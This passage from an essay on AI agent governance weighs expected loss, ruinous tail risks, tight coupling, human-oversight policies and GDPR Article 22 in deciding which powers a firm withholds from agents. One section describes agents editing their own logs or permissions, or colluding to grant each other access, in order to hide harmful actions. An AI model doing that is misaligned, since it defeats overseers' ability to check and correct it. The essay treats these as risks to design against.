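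A financial interest doesn't make the argument wrong. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview because of the damage it could do, which presumably cost the company sales. It expected to release models of similar ability more broadly once defenders had strengthened critical systems and safeguards had matured. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's 2026 safety policy sets no requirement a model must meet before release. On his reading, Anthropic has also withdrawn its commitment not to release potentially unsafe models, because rivals would carry on anyway. A customer should therefore use Anthropic's measurements, which are often the best available, but weigh the risks and benefits itself.

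### Losses that an average hides

At 1,000 runs a month and a catch rate of 89%, the agent in the example brings in $240,000 a year against an expected loss of $132,000. That loss is an average. In most years the firm loses nothing, but about once in eight years it loses at least $1 million. If the firm has $400,000 in reserve, running the agent gives it roughly a one in eight chance of bankruptcy in the first year, even though the agent brings in more than it loses on average.

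Insurance can sometimes solve this by turning a rare ruinous loss into a regular premium, which the firm would include in *K*. It works less well if thousands of insured firms use the same model, because one attack could hit them all in the same week. It also pays the firm, not the patients whose medical records become public. When the loss is ruinous or irreversible, the firm should first look for a hard limit that makes it survivable, and withhold the power if it finds none.

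An average also doesn't help when nobody can estimate *p*. A grid operator might want an agent to decide which districts lose power in an emergency. The operator can't black out a region 16,500 times to test the agent, and simulated blackouts would be as incomplete a test as simulated nuclear false alarms. The agent can still advise, and it can act by itself in small incidents that happen every week. But its record in those incidents shows little about how it would handle a regional collapse.

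Other failures spread too fast for anyone to intervene. Perrow called a system "tightly coupled" when its processes run quickly, can't be delayed, and can't be isolated from one another, and "interactively complex" when separate small failures can combine in ways the designers didn't foresee. He argued that some accidents are inevitable in a system with both properties, and that for a critical period the people in charge won't understand what is happening.

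Piccard describes four failures within the first thirteen seconds of the Three Mile Island accident. One was a valve that stayed open for 140 minutes and released a third of the reactor's coolant. A light in the control room indicated that the valve was closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. An agent's logs can have the same defect if they record the commands the agent issued but not what happened to the data.

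Firms can often loosen the coupling. If an agent pays suppliers by instant transfer, nobody has time to catch a mistake. If it adds the same payments to a file that the bank processes the next morning, an employee has until then to notice that one supplier is listed forty times. Perrow thought air traffic control had become safer in roughly this way, as better organisation and technical fixes reduced its complexity and coupling. If a firm can't slow the process down or undo its results, it should withhold the task from the agent.

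### Abandon, restrict or tolerate

Perrow used two measures to decide what society should do about a dangerous technology. One was its potential for catastrophe, and the other was the cost of the alternatives. Piccard summarises the result:

| Perrow's choice | When it applies | His examples |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon | High potential for catastrophe, cheap alternatives | Nuclear power, nuclear weapons |
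| Restrict | Somewhat less danger, or more expensive alternatives | Some marine transport, DNA research |
| Tolerate and improve | Low risk, expensive alternatives, or both | Chemical plants, air traffic control, mining, road safety |

The two measures resemble *L* and *B*, but Perrow didn't need a precise value for *p*. He judged from a system's structure whether a catastrophe was possible and then looked at what people would lose by doing without the system. A firm can do the same when it has no failure rate it trusts.

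The choice between tolerating, restricting and abandoning works better when it is made for each power an agent might have than for agents as a whole. A shop might tolerate an agent that drafts product descriptions, since a bad one does little harm. It might let an agent give refunds, but only up to $50 a customer. It should probably abandon the idea of letting an agent change the shop's bank details, because the shop may do this once in five years, it takes a person ten minutes, and a mistake could divert all the shop's income.

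Perrow's classifications are open to dispute. His 1984 book put chemical plants among the technologies to tolerate, and the Bhopal gas leak happened that December. Because he was studying accidents, he also left out the routine pollution from burning fossil fuels, so his analysis understates the harm of abandoning nuclear power if coal replaces it.

### Powers over the agent's own limits

An agent's power to change its own permissions doesn't fit the inequality, because the loss has no fixed size. An agent that can grant itself access to payroll can do as much damage as one that already has it, and the same is true of every other system it could give itself access to.

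Letting an agent edit its own logs is worse in one respect, because the firm uses those logs to estimate *p* and *c*. A record of 16,500 clean runs could then mean either that the agent did nothing harmful or that it removed the evidence. A better record can't show which, because the agent could have edited that too.

Preventing an agent from altering its log or changing its own permissions has little downside. The software that runs the agent can write the log to storage where nobody can alter old entries, and an administrator can change permissions in a few minutes. The agent can still request more access and explain why it needs it.

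Companies that build agents have a harder case, because a coding agent may work on the software that records agents' actions. The agent can write that code but shouldn't be able to install it, and the person who installs it shouldn't rely on the agent's summary of the change. Two agents also shouldn't manage each other's permissions, since each could grant the other permissions that it can't grant itself.

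### Justifying the use before designing the oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. The policies then do harm, because they make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and let the vendor and the agency escape accountability, while the blame falls on the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

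Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm for a decision before they design any oversight, which reverses the usual order. They should consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Green treats a human decision as the default and supports banning some uses outright. If an agency still wants to rely on human oversight, it must produce evidence that the oversight works. The agency can adopt the algorithm only if the public reviews the case and approves, and monitoring continues after adoption.

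The order matters because people can easily come to treat planned oversight as a reason to use the agent. For example, someone proposes letting an agent cut off housing benefit, a colleague objects, and they settle on having a caseworker approve each decision. Nobody has asked whether an agent should be making these decisions, or checked whether a caseworker with 80 approvals a day would notice a bad decision. Under Green's proposal, the agency would have to answer both questions before it bought the software.

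Public review of every algorithm would be slow, and Green wrote about governments, which can cut off someone's income or lock them up. A company deciding whether an agent may tidy its database doesn't need a public vote. With little effort, it can still ask the questions in the same order and require evidence that reviewers catch mistakes.

### Article 22 and decisions about people

The EU already requires a version of this default. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This would normally cover an agent that dismisses workers or closes their accounts, but probably not one that merges duplicate customer records.

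In *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, the lawyer Thomas Helbing explains that Article 22 works as a prohibition, so it protects even people who have never heard of it. He connects it with human dignity and the idea that nobody should be the mere object of a machine's decision, a reason that doesn't depend on the machine's error rate.

But the prohibition has large exceptions. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* explains that an organisation may automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the law authorises it, or if the person expressly consents. The organisation must then provide safeguards, which may include the right to human intervention. Consent is a sensible exception for someone who expects fairer treatment from a machine than from a loan officer. It means less when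 an employer asks for it, because refusing may be risky.

A person's involvement also has to be real. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a case in which four Uber drivers challenged the closure of their accounts after the company's systems flagged suspected fraud. The court found that Uber hadn't shown meaningful human intervention for three of them. Nobody had heard their side, and Uber hadn't shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

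Those are good tests for any approver. An employee who sees only the agent's recommendation, or who would get into trouble for rejecting it, isn't making the decision in any useful sense.

Article 22 may become weaker, though the law has not changed so far. At present, an organisation has a harder time arguing that it needs to automate a decision if a person could have made it just as effectively. Turki reports that under a European Commission proposal, a human alternative would no longer be enough by itself to show that automation was unnecessary. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early draft from the member states had dropped the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, and according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), Parliament expects to adopt its own in February 2027.

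### "Not yet" and "never"

A restriction is temporary in principle if evidence about the agent, or a change in its surroundings, could remove the reason for it, and permanent if no amount of evidence could.

| Reason for withholding | Type | What could lift the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| The expected loss is greater than the benefit | Not yet | Enough clean runs, a better catch rate or a smaller loss |
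| One failure would be ruinous or irreversible | Not yet | A hard limit on the loss, or a way to undo it |
| Nobody can test the agent realistically | Not yet, perhaps for decades | A realistic test |
| Failures spread before anyone can act | Not yet | A delay, or a way to isolate the failure |
| The agent could change its own permissions or logs | Never | Nothing, because the evidence depends on the restriction |
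| People have a claim to a human decision | Never, unless they give up the claim | Real consent, or a law passed with public support |

The "never" rows are deliberately short because most tasks that a firm should withhold today belong in the "not yet" rows. Withholding those tasks permanently would needlessly give up future benefits. But the firm shouldn't assume that a "not yet" restriction will end soon. If nobody can describe a test that would lift the restriction, the firm should plan as though it will last.

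Anyone who proposes a permanent ban should be able to explain why a perfectly accurate agent would still be unacceptable, or why nobody could ever know that it was accurate. A ban on agents launching nuclear weapons meets that standard because voters have a claim to hold someone answerable for the decision. Neither explanation works for a ban on agents deploying a company's software. In criminal sentencing, a defendant can reasonably want a judge who can hear them and who must defend the sentence in public, even if software would be more consistent. People who care most about consistency will disagree. This is a political choice, and a court's IT department shouldn't make it by buying a product.

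### Who decides, and what reopens the decision

The team that wants the agent shouldn't make the final decision, because it gets the benefit and somebody else often bears the loss. In the database example, the sales department might want faster clean-ups, but the person responsible for the customer data would have to explain a disaster, so that person should be able to refuse. Someone independent of both should estimate *p* and run the tests with planted requests. The firm should write down the benefit, the loss and the required number of clean runs before the tests begin.

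This won't protect customers if everyone in the firm gains from taking the risk. Where outsiders bear most of the loss, as with leaked medical records or an agent that controls a power grid, a regulator should set the threshold. A government agency should follow something like Green's procedure, since the people affected usually can't take their business elsewhere.

Permission should lapse after a fixed period, perhaps six months, unless someone renews it. The firm should suspend it sooner in any of these cases:

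- The supplier changes the model, or the firm connects a new tool or a new source of outside content.
- The agent attempts something harmful, even if a control stops it.
- Someone publishes an attack that works on a similar agent.
- The possible loss grows, for example because the database now holds payment details.
- Reviewers start missing the planted requests.

The second case is the easiest to neglect, because a blocked attempt looks like proof that the control works. Insulation had struck space shuttles several times without destroying one before another strike led to the loss of Columbia in 2003. As Piccard points out, the earlier strikes showed only that the chance of disaster was probably below one in five.

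A withheld power needs a review date too, or it will stay withheld out of habit. The firm should reconsider it when the agent reaches the required number of clean runs, when a new way to undo mistakes reduces the loss, or when the employees doing the work prove to make more errors than assumed. A backlog in the accounts department is a reason to review it sooner, but it raises only *B*, so the firm still has to check the other side of the inequality.
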